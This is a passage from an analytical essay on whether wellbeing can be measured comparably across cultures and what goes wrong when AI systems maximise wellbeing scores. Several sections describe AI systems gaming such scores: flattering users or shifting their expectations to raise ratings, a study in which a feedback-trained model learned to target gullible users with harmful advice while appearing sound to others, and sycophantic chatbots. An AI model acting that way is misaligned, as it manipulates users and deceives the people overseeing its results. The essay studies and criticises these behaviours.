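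In practice, people who score high on one scale usually score high on the other. Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness around the world*, gave both scales to 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries. Allowing for random error, the correlation averaged about .78. It was lowest in English-speaking Western countries (.66) and highest in Africa and Eastern Europe (.85). Mosca, Maricchiolo and colleagues (2021) found that interdependent happiness and life satisfaction are closely related but distinct. The Japanese scale also seems to apply outside Japan. When its developers gave a three-question version to working adults in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States, it predicted life satisfaction better than self-esteem did in all four countries.

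Gardiner and colleagues also found that answers to the American scale were less consistent in countries that are culturally further from the United States. Its reliability averaged .90 in Western Europe and .72 in Africa, while the Japanese scale's stayed between .81 and .87 in every region. They conclude that the American idea of happiness is the more culturally specific of the two. They may be right, but much of this inconsistency comes from one question, the only one in which a high number means being unhappy. In Kenya, Pakistan and Vietnam, answers to it were almost uncorrelated with answers to the other three. People there may have the same idea of happiness as Western Europeans but find the reversed question confusing.

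### Excitement, calm and luck

People who agree that pleasant feelings are good may still want different ones. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai asks people how often they feel excited, calm, sad and so on in a typical week, and how often they would ideally like to. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 datasets with over 31,000 people. European Americans wanted excitement and similar high-energy feelings more than East Asians and East Asian Americans did. Cultural groups also differed more in how they wanted to feel than in how they felt.

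A score that counts all pleasant feelings equally would miss this, and one that counts only smiles and laughter would favour people who like excitement. But the preference for calm isn't especially Eastern. When Gallup asked people in more than a hundred countries in 2020 whether they would prefer a calm life or an exciting one, a large majority chose calm. Antonella Delle Fave and colleagues (2016) asked 2,799 adults in twelve countries, including Brazil, India, Norway and the United States, what happiness is. The most common psychological answer across countries was inner harmony, which most Western questionnaires don't cover.

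In various cultures, some people are wary of happiness because they believe that great happiness brings misfortune, makes a person selfish or provokes envy, according to a 2014 review by Mohsen Joshanloo and the philosopher Dan Weijers. Joshanloo and colleagues also gave about 2,700 students in 14 national groups a short questionnaire on the fear that sorrow follows joy. Someone who avoids joy because she expects sorrow to follow may value happiness as much as anyone, but have different beliefs about how to keep it.

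The word "happiness" itself varies in meaning between countries. Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2013) looked it up in dictionaries from 30 nations, and in 24 of them the definition included good luck or favourable circumstances. American dictionaries once gave that meaning too, but later editions shifted towards inner feelings. So when people are surveyed about whether they are happy, some may partly be reporting whether they have been lucky. Associations with the word also differ. In a 2009 study by Yukiko Uchida and Shinobu Kitayama, 98% of what American students wrote about happiness was positive, compared with about 70% of what Japanese students wrote. The Japanese students also mentioned that happiness doesn't last and that it can disturb relations with others.

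### A country is not a culture

Nearly all of these studies compare countries, because a person's country is easy to record, but most of the disagreement is between people in the same country. The averages and standard deviations that Krys and colleagues published for ideal life satisfaction imply that country accounts for roughly 15% of the variation between people. If the answers follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the Japanese participants had a higher ideal than the average Canadian participant.

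Broad labels like "Eastern" or "holistic" hide even more variation. Hornsey and colleagues classed all of India as holistic, although it has around 200 million Muslims. They expected the Chinese to have lower ideals, but in their first study China's unadjusted average was slightly higher than Russia's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* reports that ideals weren't related to how collectivist a country is, the explanation many people would try first. Tsai and colleagues found that preferred feelings differ between East Asian groups, and also by age, gender and social class.

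The samples could also make countries look more alike than they are, because a psychology student in Nairobi may have more in common with one in Oslo than with older people in her own country.

An AI developer risks treating a national average as a rule for individuals. Suppose a company learns that Pakistanis have modest ideals of satisfaction and adjusts its assistant to encourage contentment. The assistant might then advise a young woman in Lahore to accept an unhappy engagement she wants to leave, because most of her compatriots gave lower numbers when asked about ideal satisfaction. Asking community leaders what their culture values could make this worse, since the people who speak for a community are often those who benefit from its customs.

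### What people seem to need everywhere

The evidence that cultures share sources of wellbeing is at least as good as the evidence that they differ. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) used Gallup data from 60,865 people in 123 countries to study six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In every region of the world, people who had more of these needs met reported better lives. The benefit of meeting one need was also largely independent of whether the others were met, so friendship was associated with feeling good even among people who were short of food.

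In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan make the stronger claim that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships to do well. Critics have often called autonomy a Western value, but Deci and Ryan use the word to mean doing things willingly, not doing them alone. A son who gladly takes over his father's shop because the family wants him to is autonomous in this sense, but someone who rebels because he dreads his friends' contempt may not be.

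Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) tested the theory with about 1,050 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Meeting each of the three needs was associated with greater life satisfaction and vitality, about equally strongly in all four countries. The links were also about as strong among students who didn't particularly want more autonomy, competence or closeness. If that holds up, how much people say they value something is a poor guide to how much they benefit from it.

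Both studies are limited because they measure whether a need matters by whether people who meet it feel better or are more satisfied. Their results therefore support the claim that satisfaction and good feelings have universal *causes*, but someone who thinks wellbeing consists in virtue or closeness to God could accept every result.

Tyler VanderWeele relies on a different kind of agreement. In 2017 he chose most of the domains in Harvard's questionnaire because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. The exception is financial stability, which he added mainly because it helps people keep the rest. He and his colleagues later added questions for the Global Flourishing Study after feedback from more than 150 scholars across cultures. However, scholars may agree with each other more than with other people in their own cultures.

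It is hard to think of a society where people don't care about health or friendship, so VanderWeele is probably right that cultures share the broad headings. People agree less as the headings get more specific. Two families can both want their daughter to have good character, but one means that she should defer to her elders and the other that she should tell them when they are wrong.

### Does a shared list settle the weights?

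People can accept the same list and agree on how well each person is doing on every item, yet still disagree about what to do. Weighting the items differently can reverse the answer, as it did for the factory's evening shifts.

Amina, who lives near her parents in Mombasa, gets a job offer in Nairobi. If she stays, she will have 8 out of 10 for relationships and 4 for achievement. If she goes, she will have 5 and 8. Let *w* be the weight on relationships, and 1 − *w* the weight on achievement. Then:

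Staying = 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*

Going = 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

Staying is better if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. An assistant that gives relationships a weight of 0.5 would tell Amina to go, and one that gives them 0.65 would tell her to stay.

Surveys of what people find important don't supply these weights. Krys and colleagues report that in each of more than sixty countries in the World Values Survey, people rated family as more important than friends, leisure, politics, work and religion. That is striking agreement, but a ranking doesn't show how much achievement would make up for seeing one's parents less. That amount also depends on what someone already has. Most people would say water is more important than a telephone, yet someone with running water would rather be given a telephone.

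Estimating the weights from what correlates with high wellbeing scores doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher must still choose which score to treat as wellbeing, and the weights depend on that choice. In Tay and Diener's study, food and shelter had the strongest link to how people evaluated their lives, while social support and respect had the strongest links to pleasant feelings.

Much of the disagreement that cultural psychologists describe may be of this kind. Krys and colleagues object to what they call the narrow model of wellbeing, in which meaning, harmony and spirituality count only if they make people happier. In their broad model, happiness is one component among several, and the importance of each varies between people and societies. That is a reason to reject a single set of weights, but a single list of components could still apply across cultures.

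### Three claims about culture and wellbeing

Someone who says that wellbeing differs between cultures could mean any of three things:

1. People in different cultures have different beliefs about wellbeing.
2. Different things produce wellbeing in different cultures.
3. What wellbeing consists in differs between cultures.

Only the third would rule out a single account, and most of the evidence is for the first two.

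Beliefs can differ without the facts differing. In many places, mothers have thrown away colostrum, the thick milk that comes in the first days after birth, because they believed it harms babies. Mothers elsewhere have believed it is good for babies. One of the groups is mistaken, and their disagreement is no reason to think that a baby's health consists in different things in the two places. People can also be mistaken about their own wellbeing, for example when they expect a bigger house to make them much happier than it does.

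People may keep disagreeing about wellbeing because the question is hard, so their disagreement doesn't show that they are all correct in their own way. This holds even if, unlike with health, no test could prove anyone wrong about wellbeing.

The causes of wellbeing can differ between cultures even if wellbeing itself is the same in each. Gardiner and colleagues describe research in which practising gratitude made Americans feel better but left Koreans with mixed feelings, including guilt and a sense of being in debt. A developer who added a gratitude exercise to an app everywhere would therefore be making a mistake, but only because feelings such as guilt are bad for Koreans as well as Americans.

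By the same reasoning, the fact that nearly everyone values VanderWeele's domains doesn't prove that wellbeing consists in them for everyone. Until quite recently, people in most societies believed that women were better off under the authority of their fathers and husbands, and their agreement didn't make it true. Wide agreement is still decent evidence, because people with very different lives are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, but they can if they all grow up with similar customs or under similar pressure.

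Beliefs bear more directly on the third claim if wellbeing depends on a person's own values. Krys and colleagues define subjective wellbeing as a person's *sense* of living a good life. By that definition, subjective wellbeing has different components for a woman who values harmony above happiness than for a man who values happiness most. But a person's sense of living a good life can be wrong, and someone who thinks that living well is more than feeling that one does won't infer what is good for the woman from her ideals.

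### One list, many ways to live it

Martha Nussbaum thinks a universal list of capabilities can leave plenty of room for cultural differences. Her ten capabilities are deliberately general, so that each society can work out its own version. Affiliation, for instance, could mean a household with three generations or a circle of friends in a city. She thinks governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level of every capability, and people can then decide which ones to use. She hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can all accept the list for their own reasons. She revised it after discussions with women in India.

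The best argument for defining wellbeing by shared needs is that it explains both what cultures have in common and how they differ. People everywhere seem to need relationships and some control over their lives, and they meet these needs in very different ways. This approach also protects people from their own communities, because a custom that keeps girls out of school fails to meet their needs no matter how many people approve of it.

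Nussbaum's list has to be vague for everyone to accept it. The word "affiliation" gives little guidance to an AI that is helping a couple in Jakarta decide whether to move in with his parents. If the AI's developers define the word more precisely, people will disagree again. The list's emphasis on choice isn't neutral either. Parents in a strict religious community may think a daughter who can easily leave the faith is worse off for having the option. Nussbaum would say they are wrong, and she may be right, but she can't then say that her list only records what people already agree on.

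Nussbaum also presents the list as a basis for political rights, not as a full theory of wellbeing, and she doesn't want governments to make up for a shortfall below the minimum in one capability by providing more of another. So even a developer who accepts all ten capabilities would have no single score to maximise.

### One formula, different contents

Subjectivists think that what is good for people depends on their own attitudes. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner argued that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, provided that the satisfaction is informed and really one's own. This formula is the same for everybody, but a nun and a stockbroker can meet it in completely different ways. Subjectivists expect people with different values to benefit from different things, so even very large differences in ideals needn't rule out one account of wellbeing. They also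 avoid the problem of treating a country as a culture, since the values that count are each person's own.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a similar view. It argues that AI systems should support flourishing in a "user-authored" way, so that people and communities decide for themselves what improvement means. It adds that rejecting paternalism doesn't commit anyone to satisfying every preference, however unsuitable.

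That qualification is needed because people adapt to deprivation, as Sen's widows near Calcutta may have done. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy, because they knew no other way of living. A survey might have found them fairly satisfied.

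Sumner can answer that their satisfaction wasn't informed, and they did want clean water once they learned what it does, which supports him. Cases that involve values rather than facts are harder. Suppose a woman knows all about universities and careers and still believes that a good wife stays at home, because everyone who raised her believed it. Sumner would discount her satisfaction if her upbringing had taken away her ability to question what she was taught. But every adult's values come from an upbringing, including those of the engineer in San Francisco who thinks this woman should want a career. To say whose upbringing went wrong, a subjectivist needs a standard for a good one, and it is hard to find a standard that isn't part of a universal list.

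### Could wellbeing be relative to a culture?

Relativists accept the third claim. They hold that a life goes well or badly only by the standards of a culture, and that no higher standard applies across cultures.

The view is most convincing for goods that make sense only within a way of life. For a Confucian son who cares for his ageing father, being a good son is part of his life going well, not a means to pleasant feelings or a higher satisfaction score. The meaning of "a good son" comes from a tradition he shares with his father. A psychologist who translates this into "positive relationships" and gives it one sixth of the total score has arguably stopped measuring what the son cares about. The psychologist's categories also come from a particular tradition, so it isn't obvious why they should be the standard for the son's wellbeing.

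But relativists have to say which culture's standards apply, and that is often impossible. The daughter of Pakistani parents in Oslo belongs to at least two cultures, and people within each disagree about how she should live. Reformers are a bigger problem for relativists. If a life goes well when it meets the standards of one's culture, then the first women to say that they would be better off with an education were wrong at the time and became right only when enough people agreed with them. It seems much more likely that they were right from the start.

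Relativism also doesn't guarantee the tolerance that attracts many people to it. If a culture's standards require its members to spread their way of life, a relativist has no neutral reason to tell them to stop. We also don't need relativism to explain the son's case. An objective-list theorist can say that devotion to the people who raised you is good everywhere and takes a Confucian form in his family, and a subjectivist can say that it is good for him because he values it.

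### Different questions, different constructs

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, doubts that everyone who uses the word "wellbeing" is talking about the same thing. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues that its meaning depends on context, including who is asking, about whom and for what purpose.

A nurse who asks how an old man is doing after a hip operation wants to know whether he is in pain and can get to the bathroom. A social worker wants to know whether he can manage at home. His oldest friend, who asks the same question over dinner, wants to know whether he is at peace with how his life has turned out. He could truthfully give each a different answer. Alexandrova concludes that researchers need separate theories of wellbeing for different groups, such as small children and people with a chronic illness, and shouldn't expect one grand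 theory to supply a measure for all of them.

This fits what researchers do, and it explains why a good questionnaire for patients can be useless for comparing nations. It also differs from relativism, because culture is at most one part of the context. A nurse needs a different construct from a friend in the same town, but may need much the same one as a nurse in another country.

One objection is that the three visitors may all be asking about parts of the same thing. The nurse ignores the old man's regrets because she can't do anything about them, not because they make no difference to how well he is doing. If he told her he no longer wanted to live, she would hardly say this was irrelevant to wellbeing in her sense of the word.

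Separate constructs also leave some decisions unresolved. A health ministry choosing between a programme for infants and one for the elderly needs to compare their benefits, even if it has an excellent measure for each. A general-purpose assistant has the same difficulty within a single conversation. The old man might ask it about his painkillers, moving into a care home, and whether to call the brother he hasn't spoken to in twenty years. Stronger painkillers would ease his hip but leave him too drowsy for the call, so the assistant can't advise him on the painkillers without weighing pain relief against talking to his brother.

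## What goes wrong when an AI maximises a score that is not comparable?

An AI could help the wrong people if two groups gave different numbers to equally good lives, even if everyone agreed on what wellbeing is and how to weigh its parts. How badly this goes wrong depends on how the groups' scales differ and on what the AI does with the score.

### Two groups with different scales

Take two groups of equal size whose answers, apart from random error, follow these formulas:

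Group A's answer = 0 + 1.0 × latent wellbeing

Group B's answer = 2 + 0.7 × latent wellbeing

People in B start higher on the scale, but their answers move less when their lives change. A test for measurement invariance could miss this if the difference were the same for every question.

Suppose the actual wellbeing of people in group A is 5 and that of people in group B is 4.5. A's average answer is 5.0, and B's is 2 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.15. An AI told to help the group with the lowest score will help A, although B is worse off.

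Now suppose the AI should do as much good as possible and can fund only one of two programmes. The first would raise wellbeing in A by 1.0, and the second would raise it in B by 1.2. The scores would go up by 1.0 and 0.84, so the AI picks A again and gives up a sixth of the benefit it could have produced.

A researcher who noticed B's head start might subtract 2 from all of B's answers. B's average would fall to 3.15, which puts the groups in the right order but makes the gap look like 1.85 points instead of 0.5. The choice between the programmes wouldn't change, because subtracting 2 from the scores before and after a programme leaves the gain at 0.84.

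The two formulas give the same answer when latent wellbeing is about 6.7. Below that, people in B choose higher numbers than equally well-off people in A, and above it they choose lower ones. At a latent wellbeing of 3, a person in A would answer 3 and a person in B would answer 4.1. At 9, they would answer 9 and 8.3. A company that studied only struggling users would therefore conclude that people in B exaggerate, and would correct the contented users' scores in the wrong direction.

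A similar reversal may exist between men and women. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Montgomery, who used the Cantril ladder in the Gallup World Poll. Women usually place themselves higher on the ladder than men do, but they also rated imaginary people higher. After Montgomery corrected for this, women came out lower than men. The correction assumes that men and women imagine the described lives in the same way, and assumptions of this kind have mostly failed formal tests, so the result does not establish that women are worse off. But an AI that had to help whichever sex was doing worse could choose men or women, depending on whether its developers made the correction.

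### Why changes are safer than levels

Write a group's score as *S* = *a* + *bW*, where *a* is the intercept, *b* the loading and *W* latent wellbeing. With 1 for group A and 2 for group B, the difference between their scores is

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *b*₁*W*₁ − *b*₂*W*₂

If wellbeing in one group goes from *W* to *W*′, its score changes by

Δ*S* = (*a* + *bW*′) − (*a* + *bW*) = *b*(*W*′ − *W*) = *b*Δ*W*

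Unequal intercepts therefore distort comparisons of levels but cancel out when we compare changes, while unequal loadings distort both comparisons. In the example, B's programme must do about 43% more good than A's before the AI will choose it (1.0/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one decision, similarly finds that different rules require different kinds of comparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that adding up everyone's wellbeing requires a common unit but not a common starting point. Putting the worst-off person first requires comparable levels. Minimising the number of people below a line requires only that the line mean the same thing for everyone. If nothing is comparable between people, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and no rule can meet all of a short list of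 reasonable conditions, such as never letting one person dictate the result.

The intercepts cancel only if the same people are in the total before and after. If a policy leads to more births in B, each new person adds 2 extra points to the total, however good or bad their life is. The intercepts also matter if the AI gives extra weight to people who are badly off, since it has to compare levels to find them.

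### What this means for actual rules

Return on Flourishing (RoF) divides a change in flourishing by its cost, so in its simplest form, different starting points distort it less than different units do. If the two programmes in the example cost the same, RoF ranks A's first, and B's would have to cost at least 16% less to rank equally. If the planner also uses RoF's weights to favour the badly off, A will probably get the larger weight because its score is lower, and both mistakes will then favour A.

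Ruan and colleagues don't want anyone to approve a project on RoF alone. They also say that no important dimension of flourishing should fall below an agreed threshold, and that no group the project substantially affects should suffer an unacceptable loss. These protections are sensible, but they help B less than A. A threshold score of 5 stops A from falling below a true level of 5 but lets B fall to about 4.3. If the largest acceptable loss is half a point on the scale, people in A can lose 0.5 units of wellbeing, and people in B can lose 0.7.

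Another of their rules requires the result to hold under alternative measures, which could expose the problem. But if people in B answer every questionnaire in the same way, the alternatives will share the same error and so agree with each other.

Charities already face a version of this problem. The Unjournal's *About This Workshop*, written for its March 2026 meeting on wellbeing measures, describes funders who compare health, therapy and anti-poverty programmes by how many WELLBYs (points of life satisfaction multiplied by years) they produce. If a programme improves lives, the funder only needs to count the change in life satisfaction, but a programme that saves lives adds whole years, so the funder has to decide how much a year at a given score is worth. One way is to subtract a neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

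Estimates of the neutral point range from 2 to 5. If it is 2, an extra year is worth 3.0 points for someone in A and 3.15 for someone in B, although the person in A has the better life. If it is 5, the year in A is worth nothing. Many people would object to valuing lives this way, but an AI that maximised WELLBYs would have to value them this way whenever it compared a vaccine with a course of therapy.

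### When the AI changes how people answer

The intercept cancels only if it stays the same. If a system changes a group's intercept by Δ*a* and its loading by Δ*b*, and *b*′ is the new loading, the score changes by

Δ*S* = *b*′Δ*W* + Δ*a* + *W*Δ*b*

Only the first term reflects a change in anyone's life. Suppose an app sends people in B a daily reminder of how much worse things could be. The reminder raises their intercept from 2 to 2.5 but doesn't make them any happier. Their score rises by 0.5, as much as it would if their wellbeing had improved by 0.7.

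A randomised trial wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but if the treatment changes how people use the scale, that change will show up as a benefit. Benjamin and colleagues warn about this, and also that people who spread their answers widely get more weight in the average result, even if nobody's use of the scale changes. If those people also benefit more, the trial will overstate the average benefit. The Unjournal still listed whether scale use differs between treated and untreated groups as a question for further research.

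An AI could raise people's wellbeing ratings by changing what they expect. A careers assistant might convince a bored clerk in Leeds that hardly anyone enjoys their job, and he might then rate his own 7 instead of 5. A social media feed could change whom people compare themselves with by showing them fewer friends on holiday and more strangers in trouble. A company could train users to give higher numbers by thanking them warmly for a 9 and asking tiresome follow-up questions after a 6.

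The opposite change could make a good system look bad. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a forum post, describes someone who rates their wellbeing at 8 out of 10 and then has an experience that shows them how much better life can be. They now think of themselves as 8 out of 50. Their life hasn't become worse, but they would now answer about 2 out of 10. An AI that maximised the answer would have a reason to keep people from such experiences, which might include travel, education or falling in love.

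Lowering someone's expectations is sometimes a legitimate way to make them happier. A perfectionist who learns to accept a B in chemistry may be much happier for it, and a good therapist would try to help her accept it. It matters whether she feels better or only answers differently, and researchers often can't tell. A 1978 study found that lottery winners rated themselves no happier than other people did a year after winning. The winners may have got used to being rich, or they may have become happier but also raised their standard for calling themselves happy.

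Some evidence suggests that people can keep using a rating scale in the same way after a big change in their lives. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Heather Lacey and co-workers, in which patients rated life with their own disease higher than healthy people did, but rated life with other diseases about the same. If the patients had just started giving higher numbers, they should have rated the other diseases higher too. Other studies asked people to re-rate an earlier year and compared the new rating with the one they gave at the time. The results were mixed, and the method depends on accurate memory. None of these studies involved a system optimised to change people's ratings.

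### More optimisation, more error

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers used them for control. Wellbeing scores may be good measures today partly because hardly anyone has tried to raise them.

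Some of the danger comes from chance alone. Suppose a company tests 50 features in each of two countries, none of which affects wellbeing. People in the first country answer consistently, so the measured effects have a standard error of 0.1, while noisier answers in the second raise it to 0.3. On average, the best-looking feature will seem to raise wellbeing by 0.22 in the first country and 0.67 in the second. A system that funds whatever looks best will fund the second country's feature because people there answer less consistently.

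Statisticians can mostly fix this by discounting noisy results or retesting the winners. But retesting doesn't help if a feature reliably changes people's answers without improving their lives.

Suppose the true benefits of a system's options and the errors in their scores both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that one option in a thousand involves a trick, perhaps well-timed flattery, that adds 10 points to its score but takes 2 points off its true benefit. If the system picks the best-scoring of 10 options, it will rarely choose a trick, and wellbeing will rise by about 1.1 on average. If it picks the best-scoring of 10,000, it will almost certainly choose a trick, and wellbeing will fall by about 0.9 on average. Without the tricks, the wider search would have raised wellbeing by about 2.7.

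The company would see only that the score had risen enormously. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They think strong optimisation of a score is likely, by default, to work against the score's purpose, and they want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that rewards outcomes, such as a higher wellbeing score, rather than the actions that lead to them. To avoid this, its designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since a robot with a random, untrained control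 system would fall over. In the same model, the right amount of capability produces valuable results, so a weak recommender system might do good by pursuing a wellbeing score that would lead a much stronger one to cause a disaster.

The word "fixed" matters because developers can change a score when they notice that it has gone wrong. Most known cases in which an AI exploited its objective were harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that not every stand-in for a goal becomes harmful, and that more optimisation doesn't always make things worse. It recommends testing a measure under the optimisation pressure it will face. For a wellbeing questionnaire, that would mean having a system try hard to raise the answers, then checking in some other way whether people's lives had improved. The decades of survey research behind these questionnaires don't include such a test.

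### Whose scores are easiest to move?

If loadings stay the same, the score that a system gains for each pound it spends is

(loading × real improvement + change in intercept) / cost

An AI that maximises a wellbeing score will spend its money wherever each dollar raises the score most. That may be where people need help, but it could also be where they use the whole scale or where a compliment easily changes their answers.

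Rounding makes this worse. If people answer only 0, 5 or 10, an AI could gain five points by raising a woman's wellbeing from 7 to 8, but nothing by raising her neighbour's from 3 to 7. With a limited budget, it would help people who are already doing fairly well instead of the neighbour.

An AI trained to maximise user approval can learn, without being told to, to treat users differently according to what they reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

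The researchers wrote those hints into the users' descriptions, and real people's weaknesses are harder to spot. But a model with millions of users has much more data to learn from, and a user's language or country could serve as the hint. If people in one country tend to reward reassurance with high scores, a model could learn to reassure them and to solve problems for everyone else, and the company would see high average scores in both places.

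### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

The best evidence that pleasing people can differ from helping them comes from an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three chatbots or to no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, the second stayed neutral, and the third questioned the user's views. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about things like ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

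People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used either of the other chatbots. But they reported being less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people, and their general emotional wellbeing was no different.

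The chatbot a company chose would therefore depend on what it asked people. If it asked how they felt after each conversation, it would pick the sycophantic one. If it asked about their emotions in general, the two would tie. If it asked about their social lives, it would pick the neutral one.

Leaving the choice to users wouldn't solve this. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

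The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to examine it only as an exploratory measure, not as a main test. They also chose topics because uncritical agreement on them could do harm. Ruan and colleagues point out that the main comparisons are with a neutral chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

It also isn't clear that anyone's friendships got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot which understands people without any effort makes them expect more of their friends and family. People felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. So the lower satisfaction could be a change in the intercept, with people rating the same friends lower. But higher expectations can still do harm if they make people enjoy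 their friends less or stop calling them, and three weeks is too short to find out.

All the participants were American, and the researchers expect the effects could be larger, smaller or reversed where people have different customs about asking for support. Where people rarely talk to friends about personal problems, a chatbot that listens might replace very few of those conversations.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of chatbot users, gives weaker support for the same worry. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up, heavier users spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. But earlier use didn't predict later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for current use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Whatever the cause, a company that tracked only conversation time would rate the heavier users as its best results.

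### Do small biases wash out?

Random errors in a measure largely cancel out in a large enough sample. If individual answers are off by 2 points in either direction, the average for 100 people will typically be off by 0.2, and the average for a million people by 0.002.

This is less true when an AI looks for individuals to help, because it may have only one answer from each person. Benjamin and colleagues found that random errors and differences in how people use the scale accounted for more than half of the apparent inequality in wellbeing scores in their American sample. An app that sent help to its lowest scorers would waste much of it on people who were having a bad day or who never give high marks.

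Many systematic errors are also harmless when the comparison stays within one group. If an AI is choosing between two programmes for people in A, the same intercept and loading apply to both, so it will choose correctly. Large differences are safe too. If one programme does ten times as much good as another, a loading that is 30% too small won't change their order. For some decisions, the scale may not be the main problem. The Unjournal notes that cost-effectiveness estimates for StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa, vary about tenfold depending on how people convert wellbeing into units of health.

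A larger sample does not remove B's 2-point head start. It only makes the AI more certain of the wrong answer. Economists have had large surveys of life satisfaction for decades, but Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that they had consistently underestimated how much income matters to life satisfaction, because less educated people round their answers more. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that unequal steps make estimates of relative effects unreliable, and a larger sample would not fix that either.

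Suppose an AI makes a million small choices between helping someone in A and someone in B, and the true benefit to each person is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a fair score, each group would get help half the time. With the loadings from the example, A gets it 65% of the time. The total benefit is only about 2% lower than with a fair score, because most of the wrong choices are between people who would benefit by similar amounts. But people in B get 30% less benefit, and people in A get about 25% more.

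A single large decision can reduce even total wellbeing. If a government lets an AI put its whole budget into whichever programme has the higher score, B gets nothing unless its programme does at least 43% more good than A's. In the worst case, the country loses 30% of the wellbeing it could have gained, and no later decision makes up for the loss.

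## Can a language model judge wellbeing across cultures?

A company that wants to know whether its assistant improves people's lives can have a language model score every conversation as soon as it ends. Surveying people is slow and expensive. Hilliard and colleagues chose model judges for their benchmark partly because they scale easily, and a training reward needs far more scores than people could supply. But a model may give different scores to equally good lives.

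### Predicting a rating and judging a reply

Suppose Tomás asks an assistant whether he should stop speaking to his brother, who owes him money. A model could predict how Tomás would rate his life, or the reply, from 0 to 10. It could also judge whether the reply is good for him. The predicted rating of the reply and this judgment can differ, because if the assistant takes his side, Tomás may rate the reply 9 but lose his relationship with his brother.

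A model that predicted ratings perfectly would also reproduce their errors. If a group's answers follow 2 + 0.7 × wellbeing, the model's predictions for that group will too. Opinions of AI support also differ between countries. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries and found that those in English-speaking countries viewed emotional support from language models more favourably, even after accounting for age, income and similar factors. A judge that learned from user ratings might therefore score the same conversation higher in Britain than in Italy.

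Users can also miss important features of a model's reply. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. The model more often endorsed the poster's view of who was to blame when told to reply as a close friend, and more often offered another way to see the situation when told to reply as a therapist. Ordinary raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful and noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified.

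Two model judges mostly agreed with the clinically trained raters, so they did better than ordinary people on this task. This counts in favour of model judges, but the study didn't test whether the endorsements harmed anyone, or whether therapists in Jakarta would want the same replies as therapists in Philadelphia.

### Guessing the life satisfaction of 64,000 people

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested how well four models predict people's ratings of their life satisfaction. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and gave the models a profile of each person, which included the person's country and drew on 46 survey questions about subjects such as income, health, religion and trust in the police. The models then predicted each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 10. For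 comparison, the researchers fitted two kinds of regression to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

The regressions were off by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B were off by 1.57, Gemma 3 27B by 1.80, and Claude 3.5 Haiku by an amount in between. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to other people's satisfaction answers in the same survey. But a company would need such data to tell how wrong its language model was, and could also use it to fit a regression. Errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the people an AI would most need to identify if it had to help the worst-off first.

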